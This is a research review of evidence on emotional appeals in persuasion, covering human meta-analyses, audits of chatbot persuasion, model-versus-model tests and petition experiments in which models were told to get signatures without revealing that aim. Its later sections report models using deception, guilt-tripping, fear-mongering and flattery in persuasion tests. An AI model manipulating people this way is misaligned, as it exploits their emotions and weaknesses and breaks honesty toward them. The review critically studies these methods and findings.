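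These findings only partly fit the anger activism model, which holds that anger persuades best when it is intense and people believe they can do something about its cause. As the model predicts, efficacy statements made anger appeals more persuasive, but persuasion declined when anger was intense. However, Walter and colleagues tested intensity and efficacy separately, so intense anger could still help when the message gives people an effective way to act on it.

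Unpublished studies of anger had a slightly negative average effect (d = −0.10), while published ones had a slightly positive effect (d = 0.12), a statistically significant difference. If more unpublished studies exist, the overall average effect could be even lower.

### Anticipated regret

Anticipated regret is the regret people expect to feel if they make the wrong choice. Merck tried to arouse it in parents with a television advertisement for its vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. According to Scientific American, the advertisement showed a woman with cervical cancer, then the same woman as a child, asking whether her parents had known about the vaccine. Turner expected it to persuade parents, who would imagine feeling "horrible" if they had passed up the chance to vaccinate, but Merck "took a lot of heat for it".

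The pooled correlations for anticipated regret are large. *Anticipated regret as an additional predictor in the theory of planned behaviour* (2008) found a correlation of 0.47 with intentions in 25 samples and 0.28 with behaviour in eight. Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey (2016) pooled 81 studies of health behaviour and found similar correlations, 0.50 with intentions and 0.29 with behaviour.

Much of this evidence comes from surveys that asked people, for example, how much they would regret skipping a vaccination and whether they planned to get one. People who already want the vaccine will expect to regret missing it, so the correlation would be strong even if messages about regret changed no one's mind. Converting the correlation of 0.50 to d gives 1.15, but this doesn't measure the effect of an appeal, because the people being compared differ in many ways besides how much regret they anticipate.

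An experiment on cervical screening shows how much the method matters. *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening in Scotland (ARTICS)*, the protocol for a later trial, describes how Sandberg and Conner invited three groups of women for a smear test. One group received only the invitation, and another also received a questionnaire about their attitudes. The third received the invitation and the questionnaire with two added items, which asked how far they agreed that they would later regret missing the test.

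| Group | Attendance, all women | Attendance, women who returned the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation only | 21% | No questionnaire |
| Questionnaire | 26% | 44% |
| Questionnaire with regret statements | 26% | 65% |

The regret statements appear to have raised attendance by 21 percentage points among the women who returned the questionnaire, but they made no difference when all the women assigned to each group were counted. Only the second comparison is between randomly formed groups. Women who return a form about screening are probably keener on screening than those who don't, and the regret statements may have discouraged some unwilling women from returning it. That would raise the attendance rate among those who replied without increasing the number of women who attended.

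### Stories, empathy, hope and humour

Stories can arouse any emotion, but they also reduce counter-arguing and lead readers to identify with the characters, so a story may persuade for reasons other than the emotion in it. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023. One of the most cited, by Braddock and Dillard (2016), found that exposure to a story correlated with beliefs (0.17), attitudes (0.19), intentions (0.17) and behaviour (0.23) that matched the story. These correlations correspond to a d of about 0.35 to 0.47, somewhat more than the average for fear.

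Among the pooled guilt studies, those that used stories had an average effect of 0.32, compared with 0.15 for the others. The advantage disappeared when Peng and colleagues adjusted for other differences in method, so those differences may explain it.

The guilt studies also provide indirect evidence about empathy. Appeals that described suffering without blaming anyone had an average effect of 0.36, and Peng and colleagues suggest that such appeals may work by arousing concern for the victim. A fundraiser might well call the same text an empathy appeal, but the experimenters intended it to arouse guilt, so 0.36 is at best a rough estimate of empathy's effect.

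Walter and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Nabi and Myrick in which hope was related to people's sun-protection behaviour but not to their attitudes towards sun protection. The study can't show how large an effect a hopeful message has. Hopeful messages also tend to contain an efficacy statement, which makes it hard to separate the effect of hope from that of the statement.

Researchers have studied humour mostly in advertising. *Advertising appeals, moderators, and impact on persuasion* ranks seven types of advertising appeal on a common scale. A 2018 meta-analysis led by Walter found that humour had a weak average effect on persuasion.

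### Whether emotion persuades better than argument

Nearly all of these estimates compare an emotional message with a neutral one or none. A campaign writer more often has to choose between an emotional message and a factual one, and *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) compares those two. It pools 133 samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 people. Each person saw either an affective appeal, which targets feelings, or a cognitive appeal, which targets beliefs. An affective appeal might pair a product with the word "optimism!" or a smiling face, and a cognitive one might list the product's benefits or show a scientific diagram.

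Either emotional or factual appeals could plausibly have been more persuasive. Emotional appeals might work better because feelings come to mind easily, and people may mistake that ease for agreement. Factual appeals might work better because people whose attitudes rest on emotion may be well practised at resisting emotional messages. The two kinds could also be about equally persuasive overall if emotional people respond to emotional appeals and analytical people to factual ones.

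Ng and colleagues left out stories, metaphors and messages framed as gains or losses, because these affect both feelings and beliefs. They also left out ratings of the message itself, because a person can like an advertisement without caring about the product. They counted only intentions, behaviour and attitudes towards the thing promoted, and averaged these where a study measured more than one.

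Emotional appeals were slightly more persuasive than factual ones, by an average of d = 0.105 (interval 0.034 to 0.176). If 20% of readers donate after a factual message, a difference this size means about 23% would donate after an emotional one. This result agrees with earlier work on advertising by Hornik, Ofir and Rachamim, *Quantitative evaluation of persuasive appeals using comparative meta-analysis*, and with O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that most choices about how to write a message make little difference.

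The average effect is small, but results vary widely between studies, with some favoring facts and others emotion. Ng and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a similar new study could lie anywhere from −0.655, a considerable advantage for facts, to 0.865, a larger advantage for emotion. If the true effects follow a bell curve, facts work better in about two out of five cases. The researchers conclude that ordinary persuaders are fairly accurate in believing that emotion works better, but someone who always chose the emotional version would often choose the weaker one.

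Part of the variation was related to culture. Ng and colleagues scored each country from 0 to 100 on a standard index of individualism, which is higher where people see themselves as independent of others and lower in collectivistic societies, where people see themselves as embedded in relationships. Affective appeals had an advantage of 0.193 in relatively collectivistic countries. In highly individualistic countries, the difference was close to zero (−0.033), although the researchers had expected factual appeals to work better there.

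"Relatively collectivistic" here means one standard deviation below the average score in the pool. That is a score of about 54, near the middle of the index, because so many of the studies came from the United States and other English-speaking countries. The fitted line implies an advantage of about 0.36 for emotion in a country that scores 20, but few of the studies came from such countries.

The pattern held when Ng and colleagues used a different index of individualism, and neither the year of publication nor the share of women in the sample affected the results. Still, individualism accounts for only about 4% of the variation between studies (r = −0.21). Researchers also study different products and causes in different countries, which could produce the same pattern.

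The pooled result also can't show which emotions have the advantage, because Ng and colleagues combined them. An advertisement with a smiling face and a letter accusing its reader of neglect both count as affective appeals, but the evidence on blame suggests they would perform very differently.

### Guilt in recorded donation conversations

Most experiments on emotional appeals show everyone in a group the same message, but in conversation a persuader can choose a tactic after seeing how the other person reacts. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, analysed 1,017 such conversations and found that appeals to guilt were associated with far fewer donations.

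Humans did all the persuading in the conversations that Petrova and colleagues studied, so the results are evidence about guilt between people, not about how well a model persuades. The conversations come from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), which paired online crowdworkers and had one of each pair try to persuade the other to give part of their task pay to the charity Save the Children. Wang and colleagues labelled the tactics in 300 of the conversations by hand. Petrova and colleagues had three language models label all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns, using a list of 41 strategies.

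Qwen3, the main labelling model, labelled 104 conversations as containing guilt. In those, 32.7% of people donated, compared with 56.0% in the other 913. Guilt was the only strategy with a significant negative association with donating. Empathy appeals and storytelling were both more common than guilt, and neither had a significant association with donating. In a typical guilt appeal, the persuader said that children were dying of hunger every minute and asked, "Don't you want to help stop that?"

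Petrova and colleagues call the result a backfire and suggest reactance explains it. They also acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, since persuaders may turn to guilt when they sense the other person is about to refuse. This could produce a large gap even if guilt had no effect on anyone. Suppose 500 people are willing, of whom 80% will donate, and 500 are reluctant, of whom 30% will. If persuaders try guilt on 10 of the willing people and 90 of the reluctant ones, the donation rate will be 35% in the conversations with guilt and 57% in the others, a gap of 22 points.

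The timing of guilt in the real conversations fits this explanation:

| First use of guilt | Conversations | Donated |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| Never | 913 | 56.0% |

Someone who hasn't agreed by the end of the conversation is likely to refuse whatever the persuader tries. Only the late group differed significantly from the conversations without guilt. The early group, in which persuaders had seen the least resistance, was 10 points lower, but chance could easily produce that gap with 37 conversations.

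Petrova and colleagues tried to account for reluctance by adjusting for how positive and how interested the other person sounded, averaged over the whole conversation. Guilt was still associated with lower odds of donating (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.37 to 0.95). But a polite refusal can sound positive, so the adjustment probably misses much of the reluctance. It could also hide some of the real harm from guilt, because an accusation may itself make the other person sound less positive.

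The same doubt applies to reciprocity, the most successful strategy, in which the persuader might offer to give as well. People donated in 72.2% of the conversations that included it and in 52.2% of the others. But in the example that Petrova and colleagues quote, the other person had evidently already agreed to donate, since the persuader opens with "That's great! Every bit helps" before promising to match the donation.

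The gap was about 23 points with each of the three labelling models, which Petrova and colleagues regard as a sign of robustness. The association therefore doesn't depend on how one model identifies guilt, which was worth checking because all three agreed on only 16 conversations. The similar results can't show what caused the gap, because all three models labelled the same conversations. To find the cause, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen persuaders to use guilt at a set point, however the conversation was going.

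Peng and colleagues pooled controlled experiments, which are better evidence on whether guilt works, and found a small positive effect on average. Messages that blamed the reader had almost no effect, so an accusing question from a stranger may well do nothing for donations, or even reduce them.

### The estimates compared

The effects of different emotions aren't directly comparable, because the comparison conditions, outcomes and kinds of study differ. A positive number in the last row of the table means emotional messages did better than factual ones, while most other rows compare an emotional message with a neutral message or no message.

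| Emotion | Pooled effect (d) | Comparison condition | Known backfire condition | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.29 | No message, or a neutral or milder one | None established for a whole category, though some single studies backfired | Strong for a small average effect (248 samples) |
| Guilt | 0.19 (attitudes 0.14, intentions 0.29, behaviour 0.16) | Neutral message or task | Possibly when the appeal offers no way to make amends (−0.20, three studies) | Moderate (26 studies) |
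| Anger: attitudes | −0.06 | Neutral condition | Anger about something unrelated (−0.18); no statement that the action works (−0.16); probably intense anger | Moderate (36 studies) |
| Anger: intentions | 0.12 | Neutral condition | None established | Weak (17 studies, interval includes zero) |
| Anger: behaviour | 0.30 | Neutral condition | Anger between people reduces helping (−0.55) | Weak for anger appeals (11 of 13 studies on negotiation) |
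| Anticipated regret | No causal estimate; r = 0.50 with intentions, 0.29 with behaviour | None, because these are correlations | None established | Strong for the correlation, weak for any effect of a message |
| Stories | 0.35 to 0.47 | People who did not encounter the story | None established | Moderate for stories, weak for the emotion in them |
| Any emotion instead of facts | 0.11 | Factual message | Facts do better in about two cases out of five | Moderate (133 samples, widely varying results) |

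## Which emotional tactics models write

The appeals behind those averages came from people who were trying to persuade. A chatbot answering everyday questions usually has no such aim, and the main evidence on how often it still uses emotional tactics is the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues. They define "spontaneous persuasion" as the use of persuasive techniques in conversations where nobody asked for persuasion. They found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies, but techniques based on reasoning were far more common than emotional ones.

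### The spontaneous persuasion audit

Poungpeth and colleagues took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, for marketing, politics, mental health and plain-language explanations, and condensed each post into a one-sentence question. A model playing the user asked the question and followed it up in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or telling an anecdote. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 each played the assistant. Each combination of question, style and assistant ran once with minimal instructions and once with an instruction to persuade, for a total of 40 × 15 × 5 × 2 = 6,000 conversations.

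Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a scheme of 40, in 15 families, that Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. It also labelled 372 of the most upvoted comments under the original posts, as a human comparison. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the comments. The other large differences also mostly involve reasoning and presentation:

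| Technique | What earns the label | Models minus humans (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Explaining step by step how nicotine gum reduces cravings | +46.3 |
| Framing | Stressing the "good news" that quitting lowers a smoker's risk | +29.4 |
| Reflective thinking | Asking why the user wants to quit now | +18.6 |
| Evidence | Citing the daily number of deaths from smoking | +11.2 |
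| Alliance building | Speaking as the user's partner | +9.4 |
| Encouragement | Calling another attempt to quit a sign of strength | +9.1 |
| Non-expert testimony | Supporting a claim with a personal story | −7.8 |
| Negative emotional appeal | Arousing guilt, fear or anger | −10.3 |

(The smoking examples come from the instructions that Gemini received.) When the models used emotion, it was mostly encouragement and positive emotional appeals, which were both among their six most common techniques. Negative emotional appeals were more common in the human comments, and only the human comments contained threats.

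The topic made a large difference. The rate of encouragement was 53.1% in replies about mental health and 19.6% overall, which implies a rate of only about 8% in the other three topics if all four supplied equal numbers of replies. Affirmation, compliments and positive emotional appeals were also more common in conversations about mental health. The user's style mattered less. Models used more encouragement when users vented and more compliments when they told anecdotes, but logical appeals remained the most common tactic whatever the style. Poungpeth and colleagues worry that so much encouragement could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how the replies affected people.

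Qwen3 relied on emotion more than the other four models. It used positive emotional appeals 11.1 percentage points more than average, affirmation 7.3 points more and encouragement 5.4 points more. Its mix of techniques was also the closest to the human mix on Poungpeth and colleagues' main measure of similarity. Claude Sonnet 4, which relied most on logic and evidence, came a close second on that measure and slightly ahead of Qwen3 on the other. These results don't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that Qwen3 was closest to humans probably because of its warmth.

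### A reply to a depressed student

The paper opens with an invented exchange in which a student who has been struggling with depression can't finish assignments, feels that no one understands, and asks what to do. The model's reply has four parts:

| Part of the reply | Label in the paper | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm really sorry to hear that" | None | Sympathy |
| The student is "not alone", since over 20 million US adults have had a major depressive episode | Social proof | Consolation, or alliance building |
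| A recent survey found that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40% | Evidence | Social proof, since other students are seeking help |
| Advice to ask whether the school offers mental health accommodations | None | The recommended action |

Neither label the paper applies is emotional, but "you are not alone" is surely meant to console. If the line is meant to make the student feel less isolated and so more willing to ask for help, it is an emotional appeal that contains a statistic. If it is meant only to answer the complaint that no one understands, it may not be persuasion at all. The words are the same in both cases, so a labeller has to guess the purpose.

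The reply also lacks an efficacy statement. It doesn't tell the student what accommodations are, whether they help, or how to get them, and a 40% rise in demand for counselling might suggest a long wait. In the research on fear and guilt, offering an effective way to act was among the better-supported elements of a persuasive message. Counting techniques would still give this reply a high score for the amount of persuasion it contains.

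### How reliable the labels are

Two experts labelled 53 of the models' replies so that Poungpeth and colleagues could check the automatic labels. The experts' agreement depends on how it is averaged. The usual statistic, kappa, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts scored 0.847 when all their decisions were pooled (the micro average) and 0.597 when each technique counted equally (the macro average). The macro average is lower because the experts scored lower on rare techniques, which have little effect on the micro average.

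Suppose each expert finds a guilt appeal in two of the 53 replies, but they agree on only one of them. They give the same answer for 51 of the 53 replies, or 96%. But both nearly always answer "no", so they would agree on about 93% by chance, and kappa is only 0.48. The audit is therefore least reliable on the many emotional tactics that are rare in the models' replies. The paper also implies that the experts reached these scores after discussing their disagreements, so two new labellers would probably agree less.

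Gemini's labels were even less accurate, with a precision of 58.3%, meaning that roughly four in ten matched neither expert. This figure is probably too high, because Poungpeth and colleagues tried 18 combinations of model, prompt and setting and kept the one that scored best on the same 53 replies. Gemini was also one of the five models under audit, so it may have judged its own style differently from the others'.

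The scheme probably undercounts emotion as well. Gemini's instructions use a passage about the 1,300 Americans whom smoking kills each day as an example of evidence, but researchers on fear appeals would say it stresses the severity of a threat. The instructions label another example, which tells smokers that quitting can greatly reduce their risk, as framing, although it is an efficacy statement in a hopeful message. Gemini could also give each reply only three labels, so it could label a long, well-argued reply as logic, evidence and framing and leave out an emotional appeal.

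The audit uses one label for all negative emotional appeals, so its results don't separate guilt, fear and anger. This matters because the pooled experiments on human appeals found quite different results for the three emotions.

These faults weaken some findings more than others. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the sixfold difference in encouragement between mental health and the other topics, because the same labeller applied the same rules to every topic. However, each topic had only ten questions. The 10.3-point gap in negative emotion between models and humans is less reliable. Gemini labelled the human comments and the model replies at different settings. If the paper's accuracy scores measure how often at least one label was right, Gemini achieved this for only 73.3% of comments, compared with 98.1% of replies.

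### Simulated users and Reddit commenters

The users in these conversations were simulated. Each followed a one-line description of its style and left once it had the information it was seeking. A real person who is venting may not want information, and may come back every night for a month. The user's style had only a small effect, which could mean that models treat everyone alike or that the simulated users were too similar to reveal a difference. The audit also leaves out companion apps, some of which try to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

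The models were also not quite in their usual role, because they received a transcript and instructions to write "the next response AI would make". A model could take this as a request to imitate a typical chatbot, which explains things at length. Logs of real conversations would show whether the same models behave this way with the public.

Reddit comments are a questionable stand-in for human advice. The commenters replied to the original posts, but the models answered condensed questions with much of the emotion removed. One political post began "Holy hell" and accused Jared Kushner, an adviser to President Trump, of depravity over a coronavirus testing plan. The models received a neutral question about whether he had really abandoned the plan for political advantage. People reply angrily to angry posts, so this difference may partly explain why the commenters expressed more negative emotion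 than the models.

Commenters also write for an audience, and upvotes select the comments that the audience enjoys. Many comments are only a line or two long, which leaves less room for any technique and helps explain why only 63.4% of all comments contained one. A fairer comparison would use private answers to the same question from a friend, a teacher or a counsellor.

### What changes when the aim is to persuade

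People tend to use more emotional language when they want to persuade. In *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018) asked participants to write a five-star review of a product, and told some of them to persuade the reader to buy it. The researchers scored the emotionality of each adjective on a scale from 0 to 9. "Wonderful" and "perfect" are about equally positive, but "wonderful" scores 6.98 for emotion and "perfect" 4.72. After the researchers adjusted for how extreme the words were, reviews averaged 5.48 when the writer was trying to persuade and 5.38 otherwise, a difference of only about 0.14 standard deviations.

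In a second experiment, 288 people listed adjectives for a novel they had loved. Those offered a dollar for each later participant who chose their book used more emotional words (5.06 against 4.71, d ≈ 0.4). Remembering an eight-digit number at the same time made no detectable difference, which suggests that the habit takes little thought. In a later experiment, people kept using emotional language even when it might backfire. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire*, Rocklage had thought people might instead drop emotion to seem reasonable.

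When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models in their audit to persuade, logical appeals rose to 77.4% of replies and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points. Reflective thinking fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%, so the models pressed their own answer instead of asking users what they thought. But the prompt described the model as an expert in "simplifying complex information" who must convince the user that its answer is correct, and a person given the same instructions might well use more logic too.

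*Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It tested 12 models on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty, using prompts for emotional arguments, rational arguments or, as a baseline, simply arguments that would change someone's mind. A program counted words in categories such as anxiety, sadness and insight. The baseline arguments contained the fewest emotional words overall, which fits the idea that models don't turn emotional by default when they persuade. In most models, though, the baseline arguments contained the most anger words.

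When explicitly asked for emotion, models used more emotional words of nearly every kind, especially words for anxiety and sadness, but fewer anger words than with the rational prompt. They also used more words that the word-counting program associates with thinking, which Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues call a paradox. The method may explain this, because counting words doesn't distinguish reasoning from a phrase like "Think how her parents must feel," which contains a thinking word but no argument.

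Four human judges also read 517 of the emotional and rational arguments and looked for six classic principles of influence. A principle counted only if at least three judges saw it, whereas the audit required only one expert. Appeals to what other people do were the most common, at 59%. The emotional prompt led to more appeals to liking, scarcity and consistency with past commitments, while the rational arguments relied mainly on authority and on what others do. Asking for emotion therefore changes several tactics at once, which makes the effect of the emotion harder to isolate.

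Personalisation could also explain some of the difference between the baseline prompt and the other two, because the emotional and rational prompts described the reader's gender and personality and the baseline prompt did not. The comparison between the emotional and rational prompts is cleaner because they differed in one word.

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) reanalysed arguments from an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and human writers had argued for the same 56 claims. The model used more moral terms, averaging 12.09 against 9.91 for the human writers. "Suffering" appeared 111 times in the model's arguments and nine times in the human ones, while "love" appeared nine times in the model's arguments and 30 times in the human ones.

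Carrasco-Farré's analysis includes 672 model arguments, but four prompts for each of 56 claims produce only 224. The larger number is exactly three times the smaller, and every word count in the paper is a multiple of three, so Carrasco-Farré evidently counted each argument once for every participant who read it. Allowing for this widens the interval around the difference in moral language to roughly 0.9 to 3.5, which still excludes zero.

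Carrasco-Farré found no difference in sentiment between the model's arguments (1.00) and the human ones (0.98), which means they were about equally positive on balance. The study's conclusion that they were equally emotional doesn't follow, because the sentiment score adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones. A story of terrible suffering and joyful rescue can score zero, as can a text with no emotional words.

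### Tests in which one model persuades another

Everyday questions give a model little reason to use guilt or fear. Researchers studying harsher tactics often have one model persuade another, which avoids exposing people to manipulation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, put together 472 harmful tasks, such as selling a dubious financial plan, and 100 ethically neutral ones. They tested eight models on the harmful tasks and four of those on the neutral ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each conversation for 15 unethical tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Unlike the audit's scheme, theirs separates the unpleasant emotions, defining guilt-tripping as making people feel guilty for not complying and fear-mongering as exaggerating a threat to scare them into it.

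On the harmful tasks, deception and "manipulative emotional appeals" were the most common tactics in most models. Models also used emotional tactics on the neutral tasks, particularly when they knew the other party's weaknesses:

| Persuader and tactic, neutral tasks | Weaknesses hidden | Weaknesses known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, manipulative emotional appeals | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guilt-tripping | 0.70 | 1.28 |
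| Llama 3.1 8B, manipulative emotional appeals | 0.47 | 1.07 |

These scores don't show how often a model would use guilt without being told to. The persuader's instructions listed and defined the tactics, and where they described the other party's weaknesses, they included a direction to use that information carefully. The rise in the last column therefore mostly measures how far the model follows instructions. This matters because someone with bad intentions could write the same instructions, but the audit measured something different.

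Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more of the harmful tasks than any other model, yet used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a gap in its safety training. Because each model's score covers only the tasks it agreed to do, the result may also reflect differences between the tasks Claude accepted and those it refused.

Doctoral students confirmed 92.6% of the judge's scores, but they were reviewing scores it had already given, which tends to produce agreement. A high rate is also easy to reach for rare tactics. If fear-mongering occurs in 5% of conversations, a judge that never reports it is right 95% of the time. The judge's instructions also emphasized not missing any unethical tactic, which probably raised the counts.

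The results on persuasion are partly circular. GPT-4o played the person being persuaded, and in one version its instructions described someone on whom guilt-tripping and fear-mongering work especially well. The judge rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's persuasion at 4.43 out of 5 with this character and 3.27 with one whose instructions described strong resistance. Because GPT-4o was playing the characters it was given, the difference isn't evidence that emotionally sensitive people give in to guilt more easily.

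Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure of success. One model tried to convince another of a false fact, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich, and succeeded if the listener then gave the false answer. The researchers compared 11 strategies with a prompt that suggested none. In this part of the study each model tried to persuade a copy of itself:

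| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None suggested | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% |
| Flattery | 20.8% | 34.1% | 65.5% |
| Affective forecasting | 25.9% | 43.0% | 68.9% |
| Repetition | 26.0% | 55.3% | 73.1% |
| Fluency | 40.8% | 53.2% | 76.1% |

Affective forecasting, which in psychology means predicting how one will feel later, made little difference to success. Flattery lowered success in all three models and in GPT-4o. Yet models often used flattery when nobody suggested a strategy. GPT-4o labelled it the main tactic in 29% of Falcon's attempts and 26% of Qwen's. The listeners were models, so flattery may not lower success with people.

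Flattery might still work on people, because a compliment may please them and incline them to agree. For a model completing a sentence about Eugen Roth, a compliment is mostly irrelevant text. Repeating "Paris" supplies the wanted answer several times, which may be enough to make the model produce it. None of these tests measures felt emotion or whether anyone would give money, change a habit or still hold the new belief a week later.

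Automated tests also rank models differently on persuasiveness. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine tests, including adapted versions of those by Liu and colleagues and by Ju and colleagues, on the same 15 models. The rankings from the eight reliable tests had an average correlation of only 0.25, and among the five most advanced models the average was zero. Random error in the scores was too small to explain these differences.

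Part of it came from models being unwilling, rather than unable, to persuade. Excluding open refusals raised the average correlation only to 0.34, but some models also refused indirectly. In the false-fact test, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs, and each correction counted as a failure to persuade. When it argued for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models.

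## Experiments that give a model an emotional strategy

To learn whether a strategy gets people to sign or give anything, researchers have to assign it to a model, let the model talk with people, and record what the people do, because tests in which one model persuades another can't show this. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies this way in the second of their two petition experiments. Two were explicitly emotional, and both raised signing by between 16 and 21 percentage points, but strategies based on plans, commitments and facts had effects of about the same size.

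### Eight ways to ask for a signature

In March 2026, 9,950 UK adults each chatted with GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 2,000 of them, the control group, talked about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. The others, about 1,000 for each strategy, talked about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked the button to sign.

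| Strategy | What the model had to do | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the seven strategies below | 23.7 |
| If-then plans | Help the person settle when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Escalating commitments | Lead the person from shared values to an intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
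| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how it would feel to have done nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show that individual actions have measurable results | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 |

The emotional activation prompt told the model to use vivid imagery, show the situation through the eyes of those affected, and present it as an injustice. It therefore mixed two emotions that have had different results in research on human appeals. Descriptions of suffering that blamed no one worked comparatively well among guilt appeals, whereas anger had no detectable average effect on attitudes. Even a large effect from this prompt wouldn't show which emotion had helped.

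The pooled evidence on anticipated regret is mostly correlational, but Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people at random. We can therefore be confident that a conversation about regret produces more signatures than one about fluoride. Because the fluoride conversation was unrelated, though, the comparison doesn't show how much the regret itself contributed.

Given the overall rise of 19.7 points, the four strategies in the middle of the table averaged about 19 points if the groups were of equal size, and the two emotional ones together averaged at least 17. The emotional strategies probably did slightly better than issue information, by at most 4.4 points each. If about a third of people signed after the issue-information conversation, an extra 4.4 points would be a d of about 0.11, close to the average advantage of 0.105 that Ng and colleagues found for emotional over factual messages.

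The real advantage could also be zero, because with about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on the difference between any two strategies is roughly 4 points. The eight strategies differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.002), but that result comes mostly from the gap between the combined strategy and issue information.

The choice of strategy may matter no more than the choice of model or petition. The same issue-information prompt raised signing by 12 points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 16.2 points in the second. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues kept two of the earlier models, added two newer ones and replaced two of the petitions. Those changes, together with a new sample of people, shifted the result by about as much as replacing facts with emotion could have.

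The effects on donations were smaller than the effects on signing. In the second experiment, people could direct 25p to the organisation behind the petition, to the charity evaluator GiveWell, or to neither. The persuasive conversations raised the share who chose the organisation by 6.1 percentage points. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation an average of 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. A chatbot would probably be less effective at getting £10 donations for a relief fund than at getting signatures.

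All the participants were also paid to talk to the model, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that getting people into such a conversation may be the harder problem outside a survey. On Change.org, an ordinary petition site, a "write with AI" tool changed the petitions but not how successful they were, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025). That tool helps people write petitions and doesn't talk with potential signers, so this finding is compatible with the survey results.

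### What people reported feeling

After the conversation, participants answered a set of questions for each of the seven single strategies, including one set about emotion and one about regret. They rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced what each strategy was meant to produce. Participants generally scored highest on the set that matched the strategy they had encountered. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the strategies broadly succeeded in producing the intended states of mind.

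This pattern shows that the strategies had different psychological effects, but it could arise even if the emotional prompt hardly changed what people felt. Suppose the emotional group scores 60 on the emotion questions and 55 on the information questions, while the information group scores 58 and 65. Each group scores higher on its own set of questions, but the emotional prompt raised felt emotion by only 2 points more than the information prompt did. Comparing different groups' answers to the same questions is a better test. The researchers planned to do this by comparing each strategy with the average of the other seven.

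People also answered the emotion questions after deciding whether to sign. Someone who has just signed a petition about child poverty may remember the conversation as more moving than it was, so signing may have raised the emotion ratings, rather than emotion leading people to sign.

O'Keefe's conditions for crediting an emotion with a persuasive effect include showing that the feeling goes along with being persuaded. The petition article makes this kind of comparison for learning, by checking whether strategies from which people said they learned more also had larger effects, but it reports no such result for emotion. The closest evidence is the combined strategy, which scored high on nearly every set of questions and produced the most signatures. That result is equally consistent with emotion contributing and with the plans and commitments producing the whole effect.

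### Why the facts changed minds but produced fewer signatures

Issue information produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies but was among the best at increasing support for the petition. The strategies differed far more in their effect on support than in their effect on signing. Their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not significant. Strategies that people said taught them more also tended to increase support more (r = 0.85), but they did not tend to produce more signatures (r = −0.16). Both correlations were almost the same in the first experiment.

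The effects on support and on signing were also nearly uncorrelated, and sampling error can't fully explain this. Judging by the test statistic, sampling error accounts for only about a third of the variation in signing between strategies. That much noise would weaken a strong correlation but is unlikely to hide it completely.

Hackenburg and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that information drives attitudes but not behaviour. The claim about behaviour is too strong, because issue information still raised signing by 16.2 points compared with the control group. The experiment shows that conversations full of facts produce no more signatures than conversations that relied on other strategies.

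As mentioned earlier, the researchers attribute the split to attitudes shifting mainly among non-supporters while signatures come mainly from existing supporters. Supporters, defined as people who had already scored above 5 on the 7-point scale, have little room to move up. That alone could create the same pattern, but the researchers checked for this and found that it didn't account for the result.

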